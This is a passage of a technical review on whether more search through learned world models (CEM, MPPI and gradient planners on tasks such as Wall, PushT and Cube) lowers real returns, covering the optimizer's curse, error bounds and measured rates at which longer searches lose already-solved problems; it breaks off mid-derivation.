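# Evidence on whether stronger search through a learned model lowers real returns

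## What is being searched, and what counts as a lower real return?

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, used a planning program to steer a simulated agent through a door to a goal in the next room. After 10 rounds of search, the program's plan reached the goal. By round 30, the program had replaced it with a plan that scored higher in its model of the rooms but left the agent on the wrong side of the wall.

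Programs of this kind use two components to choose actions. A neural network, called the learned model or world model, predicts what will follow from a given state and action. A search procedure, called the planner, looks for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *DINO-WM* that a planner can take on a new goal by searching again through the same model, whereas a network that maps observations straight to actions copes only with situations like those in its training.

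The model makes mistakes, and the planner ranks plans only by the model's scores. It may pick a plan because the model overrates it, which researchers call model exploitation. More search should give better plans when the model is exact and the score is sound, but it may give worse ones when the model is inexact. Experimental results differ on how often that happens.

### The model, the plan and the score

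A learned model is trained on recordings of actions and their results. Many recent experiments use latent world models, which predict an image encoder's features for future frames instead of the frames themselves. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) describes a typical one. An encoder turns a camera frame into a vector of features, $z_t$. A predictor takes $z_t$ and an action $a_t$ and predicts the next vector, $\hat z_{t+1}$. To look further ahead, the planner feeds each prediction back into the predictor with the next action.

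A plan is a sequence of actions $a_1, \dots, a_H$, and $H$, the number of steps the planner imagines, is the planning horizon. Where the task comes with rewards, the planner looks for the sequence with the highest predicted return:

$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\max_{a_{1:H}} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat r(\hat s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\hat s_t$ is the predicted state and $\hat r$ the predicted reward. Where the task comes as a picture of the desired end state, the planner encodes that picture as $z_g$ and looks for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, the distance between the imagined end and the goal:

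$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

A low cost is equivalent to a high return. In both cases, the planner changes only the actions and keeps the model's weights fixed.

Even toy tasks have too many possible plans for a planner to try them all. In PushT, a standard test in which a round pusher has to move a T-shaped block into a target position, each action is two numbers. The model groups actions in fives, so a plan of five groups has 50 adjustable numbers (Chen 2026, *When More Planning Hurts*).

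### One run of the search

The planner in the door example is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples plans, keeps the best and samples again near them. Maes and colleagues use the following settings on PushT, and *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) has the same ones for all its tasks:

1. The planner encodes the current image and the goal image.
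2. It draws 300 action sequences at random from a Gaussian distribution, with a mean of zero and a variance of one for every number in the plan.
3. The model predicts where each sequence leads, and the planner computes the distance from that imagined end to the goal.
4. The planner keeps the 30 cheapest sequences, the elites, and discards the other 270.
5. It computes the mean and variance of the elites, makes these the new sampling distribution, and draws 300 fresh sequences from it.
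6. After 30 such rounds it stops, having scored 9,000 sequences, and returns the mean of the final distribution as its plan.

Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* that standard CEM never scores the final mean in step 6, which is an average of good sequences. Some studies execute this mean, and others execute the single candidate with the best score. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat these as two different plans in *Search or Scoring?*. CEM is also not guaranteed to find the best sequence, because it can settle in a region that looks good early on and never sample a better sequence elsewhere.

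Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) also samples candidates in rounds, but it weights them by an exponential function of their predicted cost instead of keeping a fixed number and weighting them equally. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) describes a temperature setting that controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the lowest-cost candidates.

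Gradient-based planning uses a differentiable model to compute how the predicted cost $C$ changes with each action, then adjusts each action slightly to lower the cost. The planner repeats the update $a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta\, \partial C / \partial a_t$, where $\eta$ is the step size, for a set number of iterations.

Studies also differ in how the agent executes the finished plan. In open-loop execution, it carries out the whole plan without observing the environment again. In replanning, or model predictive control (MPC), it carries out the first part of the plan, observes its new state and searches again from there. The length of that first part varies widely between studies. Pinneri and colleagues replan after every action, while Maes and colleagues run all 25 actions of a plan before searching again, so a 50-action episode has room for two plans.

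### Ways of searching harder

Planning strength is how hard the planner searches. An experimenter can raise it by giving the planner more candidates per round, more rounds, a longer horizon or a more efficient optimizer. Studies tend to call all of these "more planning", though they change the search in different ways.

Adding candidates gives the planner more draws from the same distribution. The best of 900 random sequences will have a lower predicted cost than the best of 300, and if the planner still keeps 30, it selects one in thirty instead of one in ten. Each added round moves the sampling distribution towards whatever scored well and narrows it. By round 30, the planner is sampling from a region chosen by 29 rounds of selection, which may be far from any action in the recorded data. In the door task of Tian and colleagues, tripling the candidates and doubling the rounds had opposite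 effects on success, although the increase was not statistically significant.

A longer horizon changes the problem as well as the search. The predictor works from its own earlier predictions, so errors accumulate with each added step. A longer plan also contains more numbers, so the same 9,000 samples cover the space of possible plans more thinly, which weakens the search in one respect even as it looks further ahead. But a short horizon can stop before the goal. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) separates the number of steps the model imagines from the distance to the target. A planner that imagines five steps towards a target twenty steps away never evaluates a plan that reaches it. If results improve with a longer horizon, the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with how well the planner optimizes.

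A more efficient optimizer finds better-scoring plans with the same number of samples, or equally good ones with fewer. Pinneri and colleagues' improved CEM, iCEM, samples successive actions that resemble one another, so that candidate plans make the agent travel instead of jittering in place. It also carries some elites over from one round to the next. It needed 2.7 to 22 times fewer samples than the earlier versions of CEM.

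Sample counts are therefore a poor measure of search strength across planners. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) gave four sampling planners the same models and 9,000 evaluations each per decision, yet their success rates on a two-room task with ordinary actions spread over 40 percentage points. Counting calls to the predictor is no better. By the figures in *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* (2026), TD-MPC2's MPPI planner makes 9,216 model evaluations per decision (512 candidates × 6 rounds × a horizon of 3), while CEM with the DINO-WM model of Zhou and colleagues makes 45,000 on PushT (300 × 30 × 5). These counts measure how much computation a planner uses, but only the predicted cost of the plan it returns shows how far it has pushed the score.

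Replanning makes the amount of search even harder to count. Pinneri and colleagues say that planners normally start each search from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step. A planner that runs only a few rounds per decision may therefore have refined the later part of its plan over many decisions.

### Three different results

Suppose an experimenter increases planning strength and records each plan's predicted cost and real cost. Tian et al. and Jia et al. compute both with the same formula, applying it to the image the model predicts for the predicted cost and to the image the agent actually reaches for the real cost. Three outcomes are possible, and discussions of model exploitation often fail to distinguish them.

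The gap between predicted and real returns may widen as search gets stronger. This alone is weak evidence of harm, because real returns may also be rising, just more slowly. Some widening is expected from selecting the highest of many noisy estimates, which is usually an overestimate.

Real performance may instead stop improving, in which case more search wastes computing time but doesn't lower real returns. A plateau can occur without any fault in the learned model, for example because the planner has converged or because the remaining problems are beyond its reach at any search budget.

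Alternatively, real performance may fall, so that the agent would have done better if the planner had stopped earlier. Only this outcome supports the strong claim that stronger search lowers real returns. Testing that claim requires a comparison with a weaker search through the same model. If a planner does worse than another method, such as imitation of demonstrations, that is not evidence that stronger search lowered its returns.

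*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the distinction matters. It tested a gradient-based planner for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, stopping the planner after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps and executing the plans from 720 saved states. The real error, the distance in feature space between where the robot ended and where it should have been, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile, the predicted error kept falling, and the gap between predicted and real error nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The real error therefore levelled off while the gap widened. The rise from 22.8 to 23.4 is too small to be strong evidence that further search made the plans worse, and the plans after 90 steps were still better than the initial ones.

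The choice of measure can also determine which result a study reports. Many experiments count successes, defined by a threshold on some measurement, instead of averaging costs. Jia and colleagues use two thresholds for PushT. The looser one requires only that the block end near its target, while the official one also requires the pusher to end near its own target. Over 64 tasks, CEM's lowest-cost candidate passed the looser test on 53 and the official one on 44. A plan can therefore fail the official test even when the block ends in the right place. Plans can also end steadily farther from the target without crossing any threshold, in which case the success rate doesn't reflect the decline.

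### What a clean test needs

To show that stronger search lowers real performance, an experiment has to keep nearly everything else fixed, including the learned model. In much of reinforcement learning, the model keeps training on data that the agent collects as it acts, and Zhou and colleagues note that such a model is accurate only in situations the agent's own behaviour has led it into. A stronger planner would collect different data and soon produce a different model, so nobody could tell whether the planner or the model had changed the result.

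The experimenter should vary only the search within that frozen model. Comparisons between planners at their default settings do not meet this condition. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) compares CEM, iCEM, MPPI and a gradient-based planner at one software library's defaults, and by its timings iCEM spent roughly fifty times as long on each plan as the gradient-based planner did. Such a comparison can help someone choose a planner, but it can't isolate the effect of search effort.

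The plans also have to be run in the environment, because the accuracy of the predicted cost is in question. The problems must be the same at every search strength, and results must be reported for each problem, because an average can stay stable while the planner loses ten problems it used to solve and gains ten others. Tian and colleagues meet these conditions by executing CEM's current plan from the same start after every round. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) similarly plots success against planning time on a fixed set of tasks at a fixed horizon.

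Replanning makes it harder to isolate the effect of search strength, because weaker and stronger searches soon lead the agent into different situations. To avoid this, Chen replayed the same ten commands in each of 16 cases (eight scenes, two related models), let the planner make 4, 8 or 12 updates to its plan at the next decision, and gave it 8 updates at every decision after that. The agent succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 cases respectively. The comparison is very well controlled, but the sample is tiny, and every change of outcome came from a single scene. The result shows that extra search at one decision can turn a success into a failure, but not how often that happens.

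Even a clean fall in real return does not identify its cause. The model may have mispredicted, or the score may have favoured the wrong plan even with exact predictions. *IMWM* (2026) separates the two by replacing the learned predictor with the true environment while keeping the encoder, cost function, search budget and replanning schedule the same. Any failure that remains cannot be due to prediction error. Pinneri and colleagues likewise ran their main comparisons of CEM variants on exact dynamics to exclude model error. Their finding that better optimization improves performance is sound for that setting, but it is weak evidence about a planner whose model is wrong.

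In nearly all of this work, the "real" return is the score a plan earns in a simulator, usually the same one whose recordings trained the model. Few studies use hardware, and a study that mentions real robots may not have run one. Alrasheed and colleagues used 2,958 recorded episodes of a physical arm to check how their models rank actions, but did not let a planner control the arm. Jia and colleagues took two models trained on real-robot data and tested them in a simulated kitchen.

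Simulators are useful for these tests because they can return to exactly the same state before each trial, and each trial takes almost no resources. Jia and colleagues executed 115,200 candidate plans to diagnose CEM on 64 PushT tasks, far too many to run on a physical robot. But simulators leave out worn joints, delays and changes in lighting, all of which could give a planner more model error to exploit. Whether the decline in real returns would be larger on hardware, and by how much, remains mostly unmeasured.

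## Why can a stronger search choose a worse plan?

The predicted value of a plan combines its real value with the model's error. For candidate plan $i$,

$$\hat v_i = v_i + e_i$$

where $v_i$ is the real value, $\hat v_i$ the predicted value and $e_i$ the error. A positive error means that the model overrates the plan. With costs the sign flips, so an overrated plan is one whose predicted cost is too low. The planner returns the candidate with the highest $\hat v_i$, whether its real value or its error put it there.

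### The optimizer's curse

In decision analysis, analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the recommended option is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if the estimate for each option taken alone is right on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $i^*$ be the candidate with the highest predicted value and $b$ the candidate with the highest real value. Then

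$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The first inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true value than $b$, and the second because no candidate has a higher prediction than $i^*$. If the estimates are unbiased, the error on $b$ (the right-hand side) averages zero, so the error on the chosen candidate (the left-hand side) averages zero or more.

The effect can be large even with few options. Smith and Winkler took options that were all worth the same and gave each estimate an independent normal error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate was too high by 0.85 on average with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. But the decision-maker here loses nothing by choosing the option with the highest estimate, because the others are worth just as much. The optimizer's curse therefore implies a gap between predicted and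 real returns, but not a fall in real returns.

The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then chosen more often for its true value. In their correction to the original article, Smith and Winkler (2007) give an average disappointment of 0.54 for three options worth −1, 0 and 1, with the best option chosen 73% of the time.

The choice of plan also depends on whether the model's errors differ between candidates. If a model overrates every plan by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, measured how much of the error is common to all candidates by running 300 action sequences from identical starting states, for four families of latent world models on four tasks. The common part dominated the squared prediction error in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations. In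 six of those 14, however, correcting only the part that varied between action sequences improved the ranking more than correcting only the common part, even though it left a larger total error. A model's average prediction error is therefore a poor guide to how well it ranks plans.

### Two toy cases

The two examples below use invented numbers. In both, the planner draws $N$ candidates independently and picks the one with the highest predicted value.

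In the case of evenly spread errors, real values and errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's predicted value.

In the case of a rare overestimate, the model is exact for all but one candidate in 1,000. It predicts a value of 10 for that candidate, which is really worth −5. The other candidates' values again come from a standard normal distribution. Whenever the planner draws an overrated candidate it picks it, and the chance of drawing none is $0.999^N$. If $m_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the expected real value of the chosen plan is

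$$0.999^N\, m_N \;-\; 5\,(1 - 0.999^N)$$

| Candidates | Evenly spread errors: predicted | Evenly spread errors: real | Rare overestimate: predicted | Rare overestimate: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.62 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.22 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.51 | −1.97 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | about 10 | about −5 |

With evenly spread errors, the gap between prediction and reality grows from 1.09 to 2.72 as search increases, but the real result improves with every increase. With a much worse model, whose errors had a standard deviation of three, the real values would be lower but would still rise, from 0.49 with 10 candidates to 0.79 with 100 and 1.03 with 1,000.

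With the rare overestimate, the real value rises to a peak of about 1.9 at 50 to 60 candidates and then collapses. The overrated plan is almost never among 10 candidates but almost always among 10,000. Mean squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, does not reveal this problem. Over all candidates, it is 0.225 here and 1 when errors are evenly spread, so the model that ruins a strong search looks more than four times as accurate.

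Stronger search, then, is harmful only with some kinds of error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about how the average real value of items scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. The paper is about the learned reward models used to train language models, but the mathematics also applies to a score that equals real value plus independent error. If the error is light-tailed, so that extreme errors are very rare, this average keeps rising, without limit if real value itself has none. If the error is heavy-tailed, with extreme errors much more common than under a normal distribution, and real value has sufficiently lighter tails, the average falls back to what a random choice would give.

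Independent errors can therefore cancel the benefit of searching, but they can't push the limit below the average value of a random choice. If the overrated plan in the toy case had been worth 0, the average for its population, the real values would have been 1.52, 2.27, 1.19 and nearly 0. They fall to −5 only because the model overrates a plan that is worse than most. Kwa and colleagues add that errors in practice are probably not independent of real value. A planner's errors could depend on real value if, for example, its model failed to predict collisions and so overrated plans that run into walls.

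Overestimates may also grow with distance from the training data. A stronger search would then move beyond the familiar action sequences where a weak search stays, and reach ones that the model predicts badly. Pham and Bera (2026) give an example from PushT in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*. CEM lowered the predicted cost from 4.75, the cost of an expert's actions, to 4.40, while the largest action in the plan grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. The search moved away from the demonstrated behaviour as its score improved, but we can't tell from one search how common this is, and these figures don't include the plan's real cost.

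A learned model almost certainly makes some ranking errors. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another when the environment ranks them the other way round. It proves that, over sufficiently large sets of policies, a model must reverse at least one pair unless it orders all policies exactly as the environment does or rates them all equally. The proof shows only that a reversed pair exists, and a planner may never encounter it or may lose little from it. In the case of evenly spread errors, many pairs are reversed and more search still helps.

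### How a search reaches overrated plans

The toy planner draws its candidates independently, which is a slow way to find anything rare. If the model badly overrated one sequence in a million, 9,000 independent draws would include such a sequence less than 1% of the time. CEM can reach such sequences sooner because each round builds on the best candidates from the last. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, by De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, presents the method as a tool for simulating rare events as well as for optimization. A planner that uses CEM to find exceptionally good plans can find exceptionally overrated ones the same way.

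CEM can reach extreme plans much faster than independent sampling. If a plan consists of 50 numbers and its predicted value rises steadily as all of them increase together, the best of 9,000 independently sampled plans lies about 3.8 standard deviations from the centre in that direction. With the CEM settings of Maes and colleagues, the centre of the sampling distribution moves nearly 7 standard deviations after four rounds and 1,200 samples. Independent sampling would need hundreds of billions of draws to produce, on average, one plan that far out.

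But each of the 50 numbers has moved by only about one standard deviation, so no single action looks unusual even though the combination is extreme. This may help explain why Tian and colleagues still found plans that failed after they restricted every action to the range of the training data. The illustration is exaggerated in one respect, because in practice the predicted value stops rising once the imagined agent reaches its goal.

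Tian and colleagues measured how selection changes during a search on the door task by executing 50 candidates from a single round of CEM and comparing their predicted and real costs. In round 10, the real difference in cost between two candidates was on average 85% as large as the predicted difference. By round 20 it was 44% as large, so the later rounds were selecting mainly on model error. Some of this decline might occur even if the errors stayed the same size, because later candidates resemble one another and differ less in real cost.

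For gradient-based planning, Liu and colleagues write the predicted cost as the real cost minus the model's optimism, $C_{\text{pred}} = C_{\text{true}} - \epsilon$. The direction of each step is then

$$-\nabla_a C_{\text{pred}} = -\nabla_a C_{\text{true}} + \nabla_a \epsilon$$

The first term on the right lowers the real cost. The second lowers the predicted cost relative to the real cost, and the planner follows their sum. Even a tiny error can dominate that sum if it changes quickly as the action changes. For example, an error of $0.01 \sin(1000a)$ never shifts a plan's score by more than 0.01, so it hardly affects the ranking of two plans with clearly different costs. But its slope reaches 10, which can overwhelm a gentle slope in the real cost. A model can therefore be accurate enough to compare given plans while its slopes are too inaccurate to improve them step by step.

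Liu and colleagues found this pattern in their simulated maze. At 300 saved states, they executed eight action sequences taken from recordings and eight produced by gradient search. Mean optimism was 1.9 for the recorded sequences and 17.4 for the optimized ones. The model's ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the real ranking for the recorded sequences but −0.03 for the optimized ones, so its scores were almost useless for choosing among the optimized sequences. Even so, the optimized sequence that the model chose ended closer to its target than the recorded one it chose, with a real error of 24.3 against 30.1.

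A gradient-based planner can overestimate returns less than a sampling planner does. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the two on a simulated navigation task, measuring the overestimate as the model's predicted return minus the return each plan received when executed. At a horizon of 10 steps, the average overestimate was between 2.05 and 2.19 for every planner, and the purely gradient-based planner had the lowest. It had the highest at 20 and 30 steps, but only by a small margin. A large part of the overestimate came from how the model learned to value distant rewards, which affected all the planners alike.

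### How much can a fixed pool of candidates lose?

Jia and colleagues derived a limit on the damage that errors can do when the planner chooses from a fixed pool of $N$ candidates. They write the predicted cost as $c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$ and assume the following:

- The errors average zero.
- The errors are $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
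- The errors are independent of the real costs, though not necessarily of one another.
- The pool of candidates does not depend on the errors.

If $\hat a$ is the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, their Proposition 1 states that

$$\mathbb{E}\, c_{\text{real}}(\hat a) - \min c_{\text{real}} \;\le\; 2\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$$

The proof starts from the fact that the chosen candidate's predicted cost is no higher than the truly best candidate's. Its real cost can therefore exceed the best candidate's by at most the difference between the two candidates' prediction errors, which is no more than the gap between the largest and smallest errors in the pool. Among $N$ sub-Gaussian errors, the largest is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, and the smallest is on average at least $-\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$.

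The limit grows slowly, from about $6.8\sigma$ with 300 candidates to $8.5\sigma$ with 9,000. It bounds the loss relative to the best candidate in the pool, which improves as the pool grows, so the chosen plan's real cost can fall even as the limit rises. The limit is also loose. In the toy case of evenly spread errors, the planner falls short of the best candidate by 0.45, 0.73 and 0.95 for 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates, while the proposition allows 4.3, 6.1 and 7.4.

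A companion result covers a planner that adds candidates to an existing pool. The predicted cost of the plan it chooses can only stay the same or fall. As the errors approach zero, the real cost falls with the predicted cost. If the candidates are all equally good in reality, the real cost stays the same however far the predicted cost falls. Real performance does not decline in either extreme. It does decline in the toy case of the rare overestimate, but that case breaks the assumptions because its errors do not average zero and they fall on plans that are worse than most.

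Jia and colleagues apply the same error model to diagnosing failures. They call a failure a search failure if the model gives a known solution a lower predicted cost than every candidate the planner tried, which means that the planner would have chosen the solution had it sampled it. Otherwise they call it a scoring failure. Suppose that the known solution has a real cost of zero and every candidate a real cost of at least $\Delta$. Proposition 2 states that a scoring failure then requires errors at least as large as $\Delta$. A search failure has a probability of at least $1-\delta$ if

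$$\Delta \;\ge\; \sigma\sqrt{8\log\frac{2(|C|+1)}{\delta}}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of candidates. For 9,000 candidates and a probability of 95%, the gap has to be about ten times $\sigma$. More search is a sensible remedy when the planner missed a plan that its model would have preferred, but it is a poor one when the model preferred the wrong plan.

Their Proposition 3 describes averaging action sequences as an alternative to choosing among them when the model has large errors. Suppose a planner has $K$ action sequences from demonstrations of similar tasks, scattered around a working solution, and the real cost grows with the square of the distance from that solution. If the model's errors are much larger than the differences between the sequences, using the model to choose one is no better than choosing at random. Averaging the sequences divides the expected cost due to their scatter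 by $K$, but leaves any offset they all share. With accurate costs, choosing can be better than averaging, because one sequence may happen to lie very close to the solution.

CEM violates the assumptions behind this analysis. Its candidates depend on the predicted costs from earlier rounds, and therefore on the errors in those predictions. A CEM run with four times as many samples does not contain the smaller run's candidates, because the two runs adapt separately. Jia and colleagues also note that real prediction errors do not average zero, depend on the actions, and grow with distance from the training data. $\sigma$ is then not constant, and a search that moves away from the data may face larger errors in every round. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the propositions as hypotheses about CEM and test them experimentally.

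### Are overrated plans adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input optimized to make a neural network give a confident wrong answer. Tian and colleagues made one by adjusting a mosaic of coloured blocks until an image classifier labelled it a tabby cat with probability 0.99. They argue that planning through a learned model is similar, with the actions in place of the image, the goal in place of the class, and the predicted cost in place of the classifier's score. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts it will reach the goal but it fails when executed.

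The comparison holds for how the search works. In both cases, an optimizer adjusts the input to a fixed network and can find errors that random test inputs would almost never reveal. Good average accuracy offers little protection, as in the toy case of the rare overestimate. The score does not reveal the problem either, because the optimizer has pushed it to a good value whether or not the answer is right. On the door task, the predicted cost was about as low for failed plans as for successful ones.

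However, someone attacking a classifier wants a wrong answer, whereas a planner searches for a plan that works, and in most tests one exists. Lowering the predicted cost often brings the planner closer to such a plan. In some of the settings that Tian and colleagues tested, the final plan solved every problem that any earlier plan had solved. The best-known attacks on classifiers also change a photograph too little for a person to notice, while a planner can move far from any recorded behaviour. Tian and colleagues call their mosaic adversarial only "in a broad sense".

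A plan also gives more to check than an image like the mosaic, which comes with only a label. A plan lists actions and the predicted state after each group of them. If the predicted movement does not match what those actions should cause, a program can detect the error before the agent moves. Execution provides a second check, because an agent that ends up on the wrong side of a wall can observe where it is.

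The cause may also be more ordinary, such as errors in the training data. Image classifiers have adversarial examples even when their training labels are correct, but on the door task, Tian and colleagues traced the adversarial plans largely to faulty recordings. The stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images. After they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, most of the adversarial plans disappeared.

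## What happens when a sampling planner runs for longer?

Most experiments execute only the planner's final plan, so they can't show whether an earlier plan would have done better. Tian and colleagues executed CEM's plan after every round, each time from the same starting state and without replanning. This is the most direct measurement so far of how a longer search affects real results.

They ran their main experiments on three simulated tasks, using models that other groups had released. For Wall, the door task described earlier, they used Zhou and colleagues' DINO-WM on 148 problems. For the other two tasks, Cube and TwoRoom, they used Maes and colleagues' LeWorldModel (LeWM) on 200 problems each. In Cube, a robot arm must move a cube to a target. TwoRoom is another navigation task, with a door between two rooms. CEM drew 300 candidates per round and kept 30. They executed the mean of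 CEM's sampling distribution, a sequence of 25 actions.

### Success after each round

On Wall, success peaked at 56% in round 11, then fell to 39% by round 30 and 28% by round 60. The median real cost also rose after round 11, while the predicted cost kept falling, so the model's scores did not reflect the decline. The same pattern was much weaker on Cube, where success fell from 68% to 64%, and on TwoRoom, where it fell from 80% to 77%. Over 30 rounds, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three tasks.

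| CEM search | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 candidates, best round | 56% | 68% | 80% |
| 300 candidates, stopping round chosen on separate problems | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| 300 candidates, 30 rounds | 39% | 64% | 77% |
| 300 candidates, 60 rounds | 28% | 64% | 75% |
| 900 candidates, 30 rounds | 45% | 59% | 76% |

Comparing the last round with the best one exaggerates the decline, because nobody can identify the best round until the results are in, and the highest of 30 noisy success rates is likely to be an overestimate. Tian and colleagues also chose a stopping round using separate problems and applied it to the test problems, which is a fairer comparison. Stopping early still gained 17 percentage points on Wall and 4 on Cube, but nothing on TwoRoom.

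Going from 30 to 60 rounds lowered success by another 11 points on Wall and made little difference on the other tasks. Tripling the number of candidates raised success by six points on Wall and lowered it by five on Cube. Neither change brought a statistically significant gain on any task. The evidence of harm therefore comes from adding rounds, while the effect of adding candidates is unclear.

Thirty rounds may also be more than users of these models would normally run. DINO-WM's released settings for Wall stop each search after 10 rounds, just before the decline begins. Accounts of LeWM's settings differ. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (2026) gives the default as 10 rounds, with 30 only on PushT. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) reports that the LeWM configuration runs 30 rounds on every task, although the original LeWM paper gives 10 for tasks other than PushT. If 10 is the intended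 number, the small declines on Cube and TwoRoom also come from searching longer than the model's designers recommended.

### How many solved problems does the search lose?

Tian and colleagues define the adversarial rate as the share of problems that the final plan fails, among those that the plan solves in at least one round. They measured it for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. These add the MPPI planner, a third released model (JEPA-WM) and three more tasks: PushT, maze navigation (PointMaze) and control of a jointed arm (Reacher).

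| Task | Planner | Learned model | Adversarial rate | Failed by final plan | Solved in some round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 | 111 |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 | 122 |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 47% | 64 | 137 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 | 110 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 25 | 151 |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 16% | 25 | 152 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 | 104 |
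| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 8% | 15 | 178 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 7% | 12 | 165 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 13 | 185 |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 | 48 |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 | 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 | 50 |

The adversarial rate can be well above zero even when success isn't falling, because it counts problems that the planner solved in at least one of 30 rounds but not in the last. This weakens Tian and colleagues' conclusion that the seven planners with rates of 14% or more need repair and the other six are sound.

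Suppose a planner solves 60% of problems in every round, and another 20% are borderline, meaning each round's plan has a 50% chance of solving each one. Its success rate stays at 70%. Over 30 rounds, the planner will almost certainly solve each borderline problem at least once, but its final plan will fail half of them. The planner therefore solves 80% of problems at some point, including 10% that its final plan fails. That gives an adversarial rate of 12.5% (10/80), even though searching for longer did no harm.

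Huang (2026), in *When to Refine*, found turnover of this kind with LeWM on Cube. With replanning, searches of 5 and 30 rounds each succeeded in 25 of 32 trials, including three where the other failed. If we treat the two searches as two attempts at the same problems, the longer one failed 3 of the 28 trials (11%) that at least one search solved, with no net decline in successes.

The same distinction matters for the main results of Tian and colleagues. On Wall, CEM's final plans failed on 64 problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round, but the number solved fell by only 25, from 83 in the best round to 58 in the last. On Cube, the final plans failed on 25 such problems, and the number solved fell by about nine. On TwoRoom, the figures were 12 and about seven.

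The fall on Wall is still too large to attribute to chance. Given the counts in the table, at most 64 problems were lost and 39 gained between rounds 11 and 30. If the two rounds were equally good, an imbalance at least that large would occur only about 2% of the time, and it would be rarer with less turnover. The evidence on Cube is less clear. If CEM lost nine problems and gained none, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p = 0.004), but if it lost 20 and gained 11, chance could easily explain the difference (p ≈ 0.15).

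Reacher has the third-highest rate, at 47%, but it's hard to interpret without a success curve. The final plan solved 73 of 200 problems, and CEM solved 137 in at least one round, so success in the best round could have been anywhere from 37% to 69%. When *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* varied CEM's search budget, success over whole episodes on Reacher levelled off at 76% instead of falling. A decline within a single search is still possible, but the 47% rate alone isn't good evidence of one.

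A rate of zero is more informative than a high one, because if the final plan solves every problem that any earlier plan solved, success can't have been higher in an earlier round. DINO-WM had a rate of zero on both PushT and PointMaze, but with only 50 problems for each task. With no losses among 46 solved problems, the true rate on PushT could still be around 6%.

Jia and colleagues provide an independent check on that PushT result. With DINO-WM, CEM's lowest-cost candidate failed the official test on 20 of their 64 PushT tasks. For each of those 20 tasks, they executed all 900 candidates that CEM drew in rounds 1, 15 and 30, and at least one candidate passed on only three tasks. So CEM seldom found a plan that worked and then ranked it below one that didn't. In 17 of the 20 failures, the model assigned a known solution a lower cost than any of those candidates, which suggests that CEM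 had searched too little rather than too much.

The results don't show that one sampling planner is more prone to this problem than the other. MPPI had the higher rate on Wall with both models, but the two planners were about equal on Cube and TwoRoom. The highest rate in the table also comes from a combination that Tian and colleagues created by adapting MPPI to work with DINO-WM and LeWM. On TwoRoom, MPPI's final plan solved 172 problems and CEM's solved 153.

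Finally, only a small gap in adversarial rate separates planners that need repair from planners that don't. On the separate problem sets that Tian and colleagues had for ten of the combinations, the rates were above 10% in the first group and below 8% in the second. They also recalculated some of the stored averages that LeWM uses to rescale its features on TwoRoom. This cut the model's prediction loss on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012, yet CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. The three-point rise could easily be noise, but the result gives no sign that a more accurate model loses fewer solved problems.

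### How much of a predicted improvement is real?

Tian and colleagues found that on Wall, 85% of the predicted difference in cost between two candidates was real in round 10, but only 44% was real in round 20.

We can treat this share as the slope of a line that predicts real cost from predicted cost. If the model's errors $e$ are independent of the real costs $c$, the slope is

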